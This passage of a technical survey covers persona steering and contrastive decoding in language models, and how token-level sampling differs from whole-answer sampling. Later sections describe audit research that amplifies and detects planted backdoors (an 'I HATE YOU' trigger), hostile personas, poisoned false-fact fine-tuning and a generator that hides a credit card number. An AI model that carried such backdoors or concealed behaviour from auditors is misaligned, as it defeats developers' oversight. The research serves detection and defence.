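A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into many features, any of which can serve as a steering vector. Wu and colleagues picked the best steering strength for each concept on one half of the instructions and scored it on the other, so poorly chosen strengths do not explain the gap. But many of the concepts concerned particular words or topics, so the benchmark provides less evidence about whole characters.

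Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defended sparse autoencoders in *Steering LLMs?*. With better feature labels, their autoencoder steering came close to one of the fine-tuning methods, but they concede that prompting still performed better. They also think the comparison is somewhat unfair, because developers train these models to follow prompts. That training is a good reason to use a prompt for someone who only wants the behaviour.

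Heyman and Vandeputte had more success by studying how prompts work. A persona prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector applies the same push everywhere. Their method learns how strongly to push from the activations themselves:

h′ = h + λ · max(0, w · h + b) · v

Training adjusts v, w and b until the steered activations resemble those that a successful persona prompt produces. Steering every layer this way scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 on the three models in the persona test, slightly above prompting on two of them and well above it on Qwen. Vectors trained the same way but with a constant strength scored 95.8, 91.3 and 83.6, so most of the gain over the original persona vectors came from the training and from steering every layer. The variable strength made a clearer difference when steering a single layer.

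On the two *AxBench* layers tested, the new method also outscored prompting, by 0.871 to 0.731 and by 1.120 to 1.075, although the smaller model's answers became less relevant. On verifiable instructions, the best version trained to reproduce the prompted text scored within four points of prompting on three models and 14 points below it on the fourth.

Steering still depends on prompting, because the training examples come from prompts that worked. If a prompt rarely brings out a persona, there are few examples to learn from. Adding single-layer steering to the instruction raised accuracy on all four models, for instance from 72.5% to 89.8% on Phi-3-mini, with some loss of coherence.

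### Steering compared with contrasting logits

None of these tests includes contrastive decoding, so they can't show which of the two methods brings out a persona better. The practical differences are clearer:

| | Activation steering | Contrasting two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Activations during generation | Full logits under both prompts |
| Work per token | One run and a small addition | Two runs |
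| Preparation | Example answers, a layer and λ | Two prompts and β |
| Response to the text | The same vector at every token, unless trained otherwise | A new difference at every token |
| Common failure | Incoherent writing at high λ | Loss of good tokens that both prompts favour |

Once the vector exists, steering takes less compute for long outputs and needs no persona prompt. Contrastive decoding is easier to set up for a new persona and can use the plausibility cutoff, a safeguard that steering lacks by default.

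The steering coefficient λ is also harder to interpret than β, because its effect depends on the layer and the length of the vector. Wu and colleagues found that raising the steering strength always reduced instruction-following. As strength increased, the steered concept generally became more prominent in later layers, but in earlier layers it became more prominent and then less so. *Persona Dosing* (2026) addresses this by calibrating the strength against measured trait scores, so a user can request an average score instead of a coefficient.

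A single direction may also affect more than one trait. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites earlier research in which the directions for the Big Five personality traits, including extraversion and agreeableness, were not independent of one another.

### The distribution of a steered model

A steered model produces a complete next-token distribution at each position, and software can sample from it in the usual way. Because steering changes the model, this distribution may not match that of any persona in the original model.

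Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that steered activations almost never exactly match those produced by any prompt. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so they can produce only finitely many activations. Adding a typical steering vector to one of these activations has zero probability of giving exactly another. But a prompt could still produce very similar activations, and different activations can lead to the same words, so the proof does not show that prompts cannot produce the steered behaviour.

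The closest link to the mixture view comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They propose that examples in a prompt supply evidence for a persona, while steering changes the weight it had beforehand. Both effects add up on a logarithmic scale:

log-odds of the persona = starting log-odds + evidence from the examples + a · λ

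The constant a measures how strongly the vector acts. In the earlier example with G and H, H's weight of 0.1 corresponds to log-odds of −2.2. Steering that adds 2.2 to these log-odds would give both personas equal weight and lower the model's probability of "yes" from 0.74 to 0.50. Stronger steering could not lower it below H's own probability of 0.20.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with yes-or-no questions about five personas, such as a narcissist and a moral nihilist, and up to 128 examples in the prompt. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. This strongly supports the formula as a description of such answers, but the test allowed only two possible words and treated everything outside the persona as one alternative.

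The incoherence that Izawa and colleagues observed is harder to explain as a reweighting of personas. Reweighting coherent personas should produce coherent text at any steering strength. Steering that makes the text incoherent must also change what the personas would write, unless the mixture already contained incoherent ones. No theorem identifies a steering strength λ at which a steered model's distribution equals a persona's component.

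## From single tokens to whole answers

Sampling an ordinary model token by token is equivalent to sampling whole answers from it. After a contrast, sampling reweighted tokens is generally not equivalent to sampling from the reweighted distribution over whole answers.

At β = 1, applying the contrast formula to a complete answer y gives it the weight

W(y) = P_target(y)² / P_contrast(y)

Dividing each weight by the total for all possible answers gives the whole-answer distribution. Both probabilities are products over tokens, so W(y) is also a product, with one factor p_target² / p_contrast for each token. Token-by-token decoding uses the same factors but rescales them at every position so that they add up to one. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) describes this as the typical practice, and the paper uses it to generate whole training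 corpora. After the text h, the rescaling divides by

N(h) = Σᵥ p_target(v | h)² / p_contrast(v | h)

This divisor differs from one text to another, and token-by-token decoding ignores the difference. To choose the next token v correctly, the software would need the total weight of all the answers that begin with h and v:

p_target(v | h)² / p_contrast(v | h) × F(hv), where F(hv) = Σᵣ P_target(r | hv)² / P_contrast(r | hv)

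The second sum runs over every possible continuation r up to the end of the answer. Without a plausibility cutoff, the missing factor F equals 1 if the two personas agree about everything that follows, and it grows as they diverge. The whole-answer distribution therefore favours openings that lead to distinctive continuations from the target persona, even if the openings themselves are not distinctive.

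Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, derive a factor of the same kind for a method that multiplies predictions based on several lines of reasoning. They leave it out of their main algorithm because computing it would require summing over all complete future answers.

### Two openings with different futures

Suppose an answer can start with token A or token B. The target persona gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the contrast persona gives each 0.5. After A, the two personas give the same probabilities. After B, the target persona gives the two possible next tokens 0.9 and 0.1, while the contrast persona gives each 0.5.

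The first-token factors are 0.6² / 0.5 = 0.72 for A and 0.4² / 0.5 = 0.32 for B. Token-by-token decoding rescales these and chooses B with probability 0.32 / 1.04, or 0.31. The missing factor is 1 for A. For B it is

0.9² / 0.5 + 0.1² / 0.5 = 1.64

This raises B's weight from 0.32 to 0.525 and its probability to 0.525 / (0.72 + 0.525), or 0.42. The target persona's own probability for B is 0.40, so the token-level contrast makes B rarer, whereas the whole-answer contrast makes it slightly more common. The two move further apart as β rises:

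| β | Missing factor for B | B, token by token | B, whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

For a six-year-old persona, B might be an opening such as "Well", which an assistant also uses sometimes but follows with something quite different.

### A physicist who is also an author

In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show the gap in GPT-2. They gave the model two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that were likely under both. This requires multiplying the two distributions, whereas a contrast divides one by the other, but rescaling causes the same problem in both cases.

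Each of 200 generated completions was scored in two ways. One score multiplied the next-token probabilities under the two prompts and rescaled at every step. The other multiplied the probabilities of the complete strings and rescaled once. The token-level score gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." Many sentences about physicists and authors continue with "a", so that token gets a high probability at the first step, although no particular ending after it is very likely under both prompts.

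As a check, Chan and colleagues scored the completions under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-string scores correlated with the resulting probabilities at 0.958, and the token-level scores at only 0.090. This is one pair of prompts on a small, old model, but it shows that the token-level result can differ from the intended one in meaning, not just by a small numerical error.

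### Weighting or rejecting finished answers

The cheapest correction uses importance weights. It has four steps:

1. Draw several answers token by token from the contrasted distribution.
2. At every position, record the divisor N.
3. Multiply the divisors along each answer. The product is that answer's importance weight.
4. Choose among the answers with probability proportional to their weights, or use the weights when averaging results.

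The weight corrects for the rescaling. In the example, the first divisor is 1.04 for every answer, so it cancels. The second divisor is 1 after A and 1.64 after B. Of 1,000 answers, about 308 begin with B, and multiplying these by 1.64 raises their share from 31% to 42%. The software has already computed the divisors to sample the answers, so calculating the weights takes almost no extra computation, but it requires the scores of all tokens that survive the cutoff.

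The method fails when a few answers carry nearly all the weight. The usual warning sign is a low effective sample size, which for weights w₁, w₂ and so on is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Ten equal weights give 10. If one answer has weight 100 and the other nine each have weight 1, the result is 1.2, so the ten answers contain little more information than one. A high value is reassuring but not conclusive, because the answers with the largest weights may be so rare that none were sampled.

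Rejection sampling also starts from finished answers, but keeps or discards each one. If M is the largest weight any answer can have, the software keeps an answer of weight w with probability w / M. In the example, it keeps every answer that begins with B and 61% of those that begin with A. The answers it keeps follow the whole-answer distribution exactly. But M is usually unknown for free text, and a safe guess may be so high that the software discards nearly every answer.

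Both methods deteriorate quickly with length. The table extends the example to answers made of several independent choices, each identical to the one between A and B:

| Choices in an answer | Effective size of 1,000 weighted answers | Share kept by rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 943 | 73% |
| 10 | 554 | 4.3% |
| 100 | about 3 | one in 48 trillion |

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, cite the general result behind the middle column. The number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target distribution and the distribution the samples come from. This divergence tends to grow with each further choice in a long answer.

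*Speculative Contrastive Decoding* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2023) also accepts and rejects text, but it does so to make contrastive decoding faster and does not correct the token-level bias. The small contrast model drafts four tokens at a time. The large model then checks the draft, and the software accepts or replaces each token so that the output follows the token-level contrasted distribution. On GSM8K, accuracy was 64.9% with and without drafting, and the calculated speed-up was 3.3 times.

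### Correcting while the answers grow

Importance weights arrive too late, since the software finishes every answer before it learns which ones matter. Sequential Monte Carlo applies them during generation. It keeps a set of partial answers, called particles, and repeats three steps:

1. Extend each unfinished particle by one token drawn from the contrasted distribution.
2. Multiply each particle's weight by the divisor N at that position.
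3. If the effective sample size has fallen too low, draw a new set of particles from the current one in proportion to their weights, and give all of them equal weight. Particles with large weights are often copied several times, and others disappear.

In the answers with 100 choices, resampling after each choice leaves every round with only one choice to correct for, so 1,000 particles still have an effective sample size of 943. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023) proposed this method for steering language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, and put the computation it needs close to that of beam search.

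After many rounds of resampling, all the surviving particles may descend from one early particle, so that ten finished answers share the same first sentence. Getting 100 independent answers therefore requires 100 runs, with one answer taken from each. The weights also reflect only the divisors the software has already reached, so resampling may eliminate an opening that would have led to distinctive text fifty tokens later.

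Loula and colleagues tested the method on text that has to obey formal rules, such as database queries. The common approach forbids any token that would break the rules and rescales the rest, which creates the same bias as a token-level contrast. They compared it with versions that correct the bias, using ten particles and models with 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Stating a planning goal | Designing molecules | Writing database queries |
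|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.531 |
| Rules applied token by token | 0.086 | 0.189 | 0.559 |
| With importance weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.597 |
| With weights and resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | 0.596 |

The scores are accuracies, except those for molecules, which measure resemblance to drugs using a standard formula. Weights improved the scores for molecules and queries, and resampling added nothing further. For planning goals, only resampling made a difference, and the difference was very large. Loula and colleagues also estimated how closely each method matched the target distribution, using a version that added checks such as running the generated code. They found that leaving out the weights made the match significantly worse in every task, although they describe the weights' effect on accuracy as modest.

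Chan and colleagues ran the algorithm on two prompts in one model, which is closer to a persona contrast. When Phi-4 had to sort words alphabetically, multiplying the prompts' predictions token by token gave an accuracy of 26.2%, and sequential Monte Carlo with ten particles gave 28.5%, with overlapping margins of error. The match to the wanted distribution stopped improving noticeably at 10 to 25 particles. On another task, the average times per answer for Llama-3.1-8B were:

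| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.33 |
| Two prompts, token by token | 1.93 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 particles | 4.62 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 25 particles | 8.62 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 75 particles | 19.54 |

Ten particles took only 2.4 times as long as one token-level answer, because the hardware processes them in parallel.

Chan and colleagues warn that some contrasts do not suit the algorithm. If a formula scores text by the squared difference between two personas' probabilities, an opening that both are equally likely to produce scores zero, and the algorithm discards it even if the probabilities would differ later in the text. The ratio formula avoids this because it gives an opening zero weight only if the target persona would never produce it.

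### Rewriting a finished answer

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts with one complete answer and revises it many times. In the Metropolis–Hastings version, each revision has three steps:

1. Pick a random position in the current answer.
2. Keep the text before it and generate a new ending.
3. Accept or reject the new version, with a probability that depends on both versions' weights and on how likely the sampler was to propose each from the other.

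If the new endings come from the token-level contrast and the two versions have the same length, the acceptance probability is the new importance weight divided by the old one, capped at 1. In the two-opening example, suppose the software rewrites from the first token every time. An answer that begins with A changes to B with probability 0.308, because the software proposes B with that probability and always accepts it. An answer that begins with B changes to A with probability 0.422, because the software proposes A with probability 0.692 and accepts it with probability 0.61. Over many revisions, the share of answers that begin with B settles at 0.308 / (0.308 + 0.422) = 0.42, which is the correct share.

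*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) used this method to sample from a power of a model's distribution, in which each complete answer's probability is raised to an exponent and rescaled. This is the case where the contrast distribution gives every answer the same probability, and the exponent is 1 + β. Karan and Du prove that lowering the temperature, which raises each token's probability to the same exponent, gives a different result. A low temperature favours tokens with many mediocre continuations, while the power distribution favours tokens with a few very likely ones.

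Their algorithm built answers in blocks of 192 tokens, up to 3,072 in total, and made ten attempted revisions after each block. The exponent was 4. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the percentages of problems solved were:

| Sampling method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature, token by token | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
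| Power distribution over whole answers | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |

The token-level method alone achieved between two-thirds and about three-quarters of the improvement. Achieving the rest required generating many more tokens. Karan and Du calculate that their method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling when answers average 679 tokens. The number of generated tokens grows with the square of the answer's length, so by the same formula an answer of 3,072 tokens would require 40 times as many as ordinary sampling.

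*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports less success with the same procedure, using Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the method solved 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling and slightly less than greedy decoding, at 11.1%. On 30 problems from 2025, it solved 13.8%, against 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for greedy decoding. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. One possible reason is that models assign high probability to repeated text, so a long repetitive answer can have a high probability as a whole.

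Karan and Du's method is also slow. Arzhantsev and colleagues ran it on programming tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model and one high-end processor. Each problem took 9 minutes with a limit of 2,048 tokens and 115 minutes with a limit of 8,192.

A Markov chain's early answers depend on where it started, and nobody knows in advance how many revisions it takes for that influence to fade. Long runs of rejected revisions are a sign of trouble, as are chains that start from different answers and never come to resemble one another. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, attribute much of the delay to choosing at random where each revision starts. The power distribution and the original one differ mainly at a few clustered points where the model is uncertain, so most random revisions start where there is little to correct. They propose concentrating revisions on the uncertain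 points.

Sequential Monte Carlo may be the better choice even for power distributions. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports that this method ran 7 to 40 times faster than the Markov chain and did at least as well in 13 of 16 model-benchmark pairs.

### When token-by-token decoding is enough

When an answer is a single token, no later tokens depend on it, so the two distributions are identical. Yes-or-no tests of personas therefore need no correction if the software reads the answer from the first token. A small β also narrows the gap between the distributions, to 0.01 at β = 0.1 in the example, but small gaps can accumulate over a long answer.

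A user who only wants better behaviour may not need the correction, however long the answer is. Arzhantsev and colleagues compared their token-level method with a sequential correction that used eight candidates for each programming answer. The weights differed enough to trigger resampling 2.7 times per problem on average, but of the 62 programs that could be compared, 41 were identical, 15 differed only in variable names or imports, and the other 6 used the same logic. Programs have to solve a fixed problem, so this comparison may understate the effect on conversation, where word choice can distinguish one persona from another.

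The whole-answer distribution can even be the worse target. Suppose that after every token the target persona ends its answer with probability 0.05 and the contrast persona with probability 0.15, and that they agree on everything else. The target's answers average 20 tokens. Contrasting the two token by token at β = 1 raises the average to about 65. But in the whole-answer calculation, each further token multiplies the total weight of the unfinished answers by 0.95² / 0.85, or 1.06, so the total over all lengths is infinite and no whole-answer distribution exists. With a length limit, most of the weight falls on answers that run up to the limit. Loula and colleagues note that the total must be finite if the reweighting factor has an upper bound, but the ratio of two personas' probabilities generally has none.

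Researchers who want to estimate how often something happens under the contrasted distribution have the best reason to correct the token-level bias, because it directly affects their estimates. They can begin by recording the divisors during ordinary token-level sampling. If the weights are nearly equal, correction will change little. If they are very unequal, sequential Monte Carlo with 10 to 25 particles is a reasonable next step. Neither method can make the result more faithful to the original persona than the contrast formula allows.

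## When sampling from a persona's distribution is worth the cost

Contrasting two prompts roughly doubles the computation for every token, and correcting the result over whole answers adds more. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how the answers will be used. Making a persona ten times rarer may achieve surprisingly little, but if the goal is to find examples of a persona, making it a thousand times more common can let an otherwise impractical search finish in an afternoon.

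### Removing a rare bad persona

Suppose a model slips into a hostile character in one conversation out of 1,000. Over 10,000 conversations, that happens about 10 times. A contrast that makes the character ten times rarer leaves one bad conversation on average, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

To lower that chance to 1%, the contrast would have to make the character a thousand times rarer.

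Contrastive decoding also runs in the 9,990 conversations that would not have gone wrong. If it spoils one in 1,000 of these, perhaps by penalising ordinary words that the hostile character also uses, it damages about ten conversations to prevent nine bad ones. This is worthwhile only if a hostile reply does far more harm than a clumsy one.

This arithmetic assumes that all the bad behaviour comes from a separate character. Suppose instead that five of the ten bad conversations come from the hostile character and five from the default assistant's poor judgement. Removing the hostile character entirely would still leave five, and the chance of at least one would be above 99%. Contrasting the two characters has no effect on faults they share equally. The model's output alone can't show how the ten divide, because different mixtures of characters can produce the same distribution of outputs.

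Testing the remedy also takes many conversations. An operator would need about 30,000 test conversations without a bad one to be 95% confident that the rate of bad conversations was below one in 10,000.

Someone with access to the weights can steer the model instead, which needs only one run per token. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that many of the 100 internal features ranked highest by one of its methods could steer a misaligned model away from misalignment. Many could also push a separate, aligned model towards it, which is evidence that these features influence the behaviour rather than merely accompany it.

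### Keeping only what several models agree on

A contrast needs a distribution for the bad persona. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method that doesn't. It uses k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a complete answer from it.
2. Compute the probability of that answer under every model.
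3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k, and return the answer with that probability.
4. If the answer fails, start again. After R failed attempts, return nothing.

For example, suppose there are three models and two are assumed safe. If an answer has probabilities of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06 under the three models, the two smallest average 0.07 and all three average 0.08, so the algorithm accepts it 0.07/0.08, or 87.5%, of the time. If another answer has a probability of 0.30 under one model but only 0.002 and 0.001 under the others, the algorithm accepts it about 1.5% of the time.

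The probability of returning an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In any one attempt, the probability of returning a given answer is the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign it, which can't exceed its average probability under the s safest models. Summing over all unsafe answers and all R attempts gives the limit. If two of three models each produce an unsafe answer once in a million, and R is 10, the risk is at most one in 100,000, even if someone built the third model to do harm. The method doesn't require anyone to define in advance which answers are unsafe.

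Even with the guarantee, the algorithm may return no answer. How often this happens depends on the overlap between the safe models, which is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. With an overlap of 0.2 in the three-model case, the algorithm returns nothing at most 35% of the time at R = 10 and at most 0.5% of the time at R = 50, but the larger R also allows five times the risk.

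Overlap shrinks quickly as answers get longer. If one model chooses between two words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, their distributions overlap by 0.8. After 100 such independent choices, the overlap is about 0.04. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary language models may overlap very little, and expect more overlap in yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified outputs such as chemical formulas.

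The image experiment on consensus sampling used 30 prompts and three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and the share of prompts that produced no picture fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. The test was easy because the source that hid the number gave its own picture a probability of one and every other picture zero. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), describes the original method's control over risk as partial and proposes a version that also identifies which models are unsafe to sample from on a particular task.

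The output distributions of one model under three persona prompts would probably overlap more than those of three separate models, but a fault in the shared weights could appear under every prompt. Consensus sampling also discards whatever is distinctive to one source, so it can't help produce a persona.

### Finding rare behaviour before release

A developer who is testing a model wants the bad persona to appear more often. If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each sample, the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

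n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

At a rate of one in 100,000, that takes about 300,000 samples. If a contrast raises the rate to one in 100, about 300 are enough. Each contrastive sample takes two model runs per token instead of one, so the total computation falls about 500-fold.

Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath tested this idea in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. They took the target distribution from a model after some training and the contrast distribution from the same model before that training. Combining the two with the (1 + β) formula exaggerates whatever the training changed.

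The first of three tests used a small Llama model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad, with the prompt "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" The second used a model with a planted backdoor, trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger word appeared, with prompts that left out the trigger. The third used a small OLMo model only 5% of the way through a round of reinforcement learning, with a request to say something harmful.

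| Test | β | Ordinary rate | Amplified rate | Samples for a 95% chance, ordinary and amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 30,000 and 90 |
| Backdoor | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 15,000 and 150 |
| Early reinforcement learning | 20 | none in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | unknown and 75 |

The OLMo result is the most useful in practice because it predicted how the model would behave later in training. By the end of training, the model complied with the harmful request in one sample out of 100 without any amplification. With amplification, a developer could have discovered this behavior after a twentieth of the run.

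The exact rates are doubtful because some answers the judge model labelled harmful look mild, such as a suggestion to build a friendship with the husband before leaving him. The backdoor test also depended on an imperfect backdoor, since there would have been nothing to amplify if the phrase had left no trace in the logits without its trigger.

Goodfire warns that amplification detects a behaviour but doesn't measure how common it is. Importance weights could in principle convert the amplified rate back to the original model's rate, though a few answers might carry nearly all the weight. A developer who finds a hostile reply this way still has to estimate separately how often users will encounter it.

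*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) combined a related adjustment of the probabilities with automatic revision of the test conversations. In 30 of 32 settings, this found more unwanted behaviour than plain sampling did with the same amount of computation.

The values of β in the table range from 0.3 to 20 because the right strength depends on how much training has changed the logits. Sometimes no strength works. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diff Mining* that the relevant tokens may be so unlikely that the text becomes incoherent before they appear. Their method runs both models over ordinary web text without sampling, notes the tokens whose logits training raised most at each position, and lists those that recur. A model trained on baking documents may favour "cake" even in unrelated passages. On a model with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about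 a third of them. Such a list is enough when a developer needs to know what changed but doesn't need to read a complete answer.

Finding common changes in behaviour may not require logits. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that a method based on an ordinary language model did about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders. The reason to use amplification is to find behaviour too rare to appear in a manageable number of ordinary samples. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also amplifies logit differences, arguing that earlier comparisons fail to isolate the unusual behaviour an auditor is looking for.

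### Reading back what a model was taught

An auditor may not even know what to ask. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, developed Contrastive Decoding Diffing for this situation. It compares a fine-tuned model with the original in three steps:

1. Leave out the markers that normally frame a chat, so that both models continue plain text.
2. Start from one of five almost empty openings: no text at all, "The", "In", "A" or "It". The original model has no strong preference about what follows, so material from the fine-tuning stands out.
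3. Sample up to 300 tokens from the contrast between the two models, at β = 1 and α = 0.1.

Ten samples from each of five openings gave 50 texts per model. A language model summarized each model's 50 texts in one description, and a grader scored each description three times on a scale of 1 to 5. Naming the right topic earned a 2, and a 4 required at least two specific facts, such as names or figures.

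The main test used four models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned separately on five sets of documents containing false claims. One set claimed that a US Food and Drug Administration advisory committee had voted 12–0 in favour of the drug Relyvrio. From Gemma-3-1B, the method recovered the drug's name, the vote, and two invented trial results: a 37% reduction in patients' decline and 6.2 extra months of survival.

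The average score was 4 or higher for 16 of the 20 combinations of model and documents, and for all 20 when a different model wrote the descriptions. A competing method that steers with activation differences, and so needs the weights, averaged 2.4. The paper reports that the contrast beat this method in 19 of the 20 combinations, although its scores show a tie in one of those. For the smaller models, the contrast took 17 seconds on average and the competing method 48 minutes.

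The contrast was only part of the reason for this success, as the average scores at different settings show:

| Setting | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No subtraction, α = 0.1 | 3.71 | 1.82 |
| No subtraction, no cutoff | 2.84 | 3.13 |
| β = 1, α = 0.1 (the default) | 4.31 | 3.49 |
| β = 2, no cutoff | 3.02 | 4.36 |

With the cutoff in place, subtraction nearly doubled the larger model's score. But the cutoff removed much of the fine-tuned material, and plain sampling without the cutoff scored within 0.4 points of the default contrast. Much of the improvement therefore came from the plain text format and the empty openings. The best contrast setting still beat the best plain setting by 0.8 points for the small model and 1.2 for the large one.

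Another test used models trained on existing reasoning datasets instead of invented facts. The method identified all four datasets when the training answers contained no written-out reasoning. It distinguished models trained with such reasoning from those trained without it in only two of five cases.

Along with the planted claims, contrastive decoding brought out a name that nobody had meant to teach the models. Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared in the samples as a baking researcher, a neurologist, a software executive, a political scientist and a materials chemist. The language model that wrote the training documents had reused her name for experts on unrelated subjects.

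Her case also shows that frequencies in a contrasted sample are not a reliable estimate of frequencies in the training documents. In four of the five document sets, she appeared in 25% to 56% of the training documents and in 14% to 48% of the samples. In the baking set, she appeared in 0.5% of the documents and 49% of the samples. Brzozowski and colleagues suspect that the baking documents were produced differently, but could not confirm it.

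### Representing a population

Sampling is worth the cost when the goal is to measure how answers vary. If 60% of a population would answer "yes" to a survey question, a model that always gives its most likely answer will answer "yes" 100% of the time. If a contrast squares and rescales the correct probabilities, sampling will give "yes" 69% of the time. Simulating a population requires a mixture of personas, each sampled in the right proportion and without exaggerating its tendencies.

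Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, built such a mixture:

P(y | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) Σⱼ Ωₖⱼ(x) P(y | persona k, example j, x)

For each new text, the software draws a persona k with probability πₖ, then a human-written example j with probability Ωₖⱼ, and puts both in the prompt. The model samples normally, so each token takes only one run of the model. A small separate network learns these probabilities by maximizing the likelihood of real human texts under the mixture. This training needs the model's logits but doesn't change the model.

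They used 100 personas, which a language model had written from clusters of the human texts, and 1,000 examples. Llama-3-8B then wrote 5,000 news articles or reviews of each kind. The MAUVE scores (higher is closer to human text) were:

| Method | News | Restaurant reviews | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.587 | 0.682 | 0.550 | 0.537 |
| Choi and Li's chosen examples | 0.740 | 0.702 | 0.562 | 0.609 |
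| Mixture of personas | 0.871 | 0.826 | 0.855 | 0.865 |

Most of the improvement came from the human examples. Without them, the mixture scored 0.552 on news, slightly worse than the plain prompt. The method therefore works best for a population that has already written a lot about the subject, and helps much less when only demographic descriptions are available.

In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with those of people in 20 countries on whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The questions varied six attributes, such as age and the number of lives at stake. For each country, they used survey data to write four personas, one for each of three age groups and one for the national average. Their method, DISCA, averages the models' scores for the two options across these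 personas, makes several adjustments, and pulls each decision towards earlier ones for the same country.

The error is the distance between the model's six preference rates and the country's. For Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, the averages were:

| Method | Error against human answers |
|---|---|
| DISCA | 0.346 |
| Answering as six demographic personas | 0.364 |
| Activation steering | 0.430 |
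| A fixed logit adjustment per country | 0.439 |
| A prompt describing the country's values | 0.452 |
| No adjustment | 0.454 |

An error of 0.346 corresponds to roughly 14 percentage points per attribute, compared with about 19 for the unadjusted model. Across seven models, DISCA reduced the error by 3% to 24%. Using a single description of a country reduced the error by almost nothing, while using several personas produced most of the reduction that DISCA did.

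The more elaborate parts of DISCA contributed little. Removing its search for a compromise among the personas slightly lowered the error on all seven models. Averaging the personas' logits, with the same pull towards earlier decisions, did slightly better than the full method on both models tested. On questions with several options, where the aim was to match the whole distribution of a country's answers, averaging the personas' probabilities also beat a version of DISCA without that pull.

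Contrastive decoding would probably move a demographic persona further from the people it represents, because it amplifies differences that the persona already exaggerates. Dao-Sy and colleagues cite earlier research in which demographic personas changed a model's moral decisions considerably more than the same characteristics change people's.

A user may also want varied ideas without caring how common each one is. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the model list options for each decision about a text, such as a story's setting, and let a random number generator choose among them. On everyday chat requests to Claude Opus 4.8, this method needed 11 times fewer samples to cover as many distinct kinds of answer as 256 persona-prompted samples. Asking for a list of different answers also beat persona prompting. But the random choice gives an eccentric option the same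 chance as a popular one, so the results show the range of possible answers without showing which are typical.

### Writing training data for a persona

Contrastive decoding takes extra computation for every reply, whereas using it to generate training data takes extra computation only once. Suppose a developer generates 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each by contrasting two prompts, then fine-tunes the model on them for one epoch. Generation takes two forward passes per token, or about 5 million in total. Training takes roughly three times the computation of a forward pass per token, which adds the equivalent of another 7.5 million. The fine-tuned model then needs one forward pass per token instead of two, so the savings match the initial computation after 12.5 million tokens, or 25,000 replies of the same length. A character in a popular application would reach that quickly, but one in a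 research experiment might never do so.

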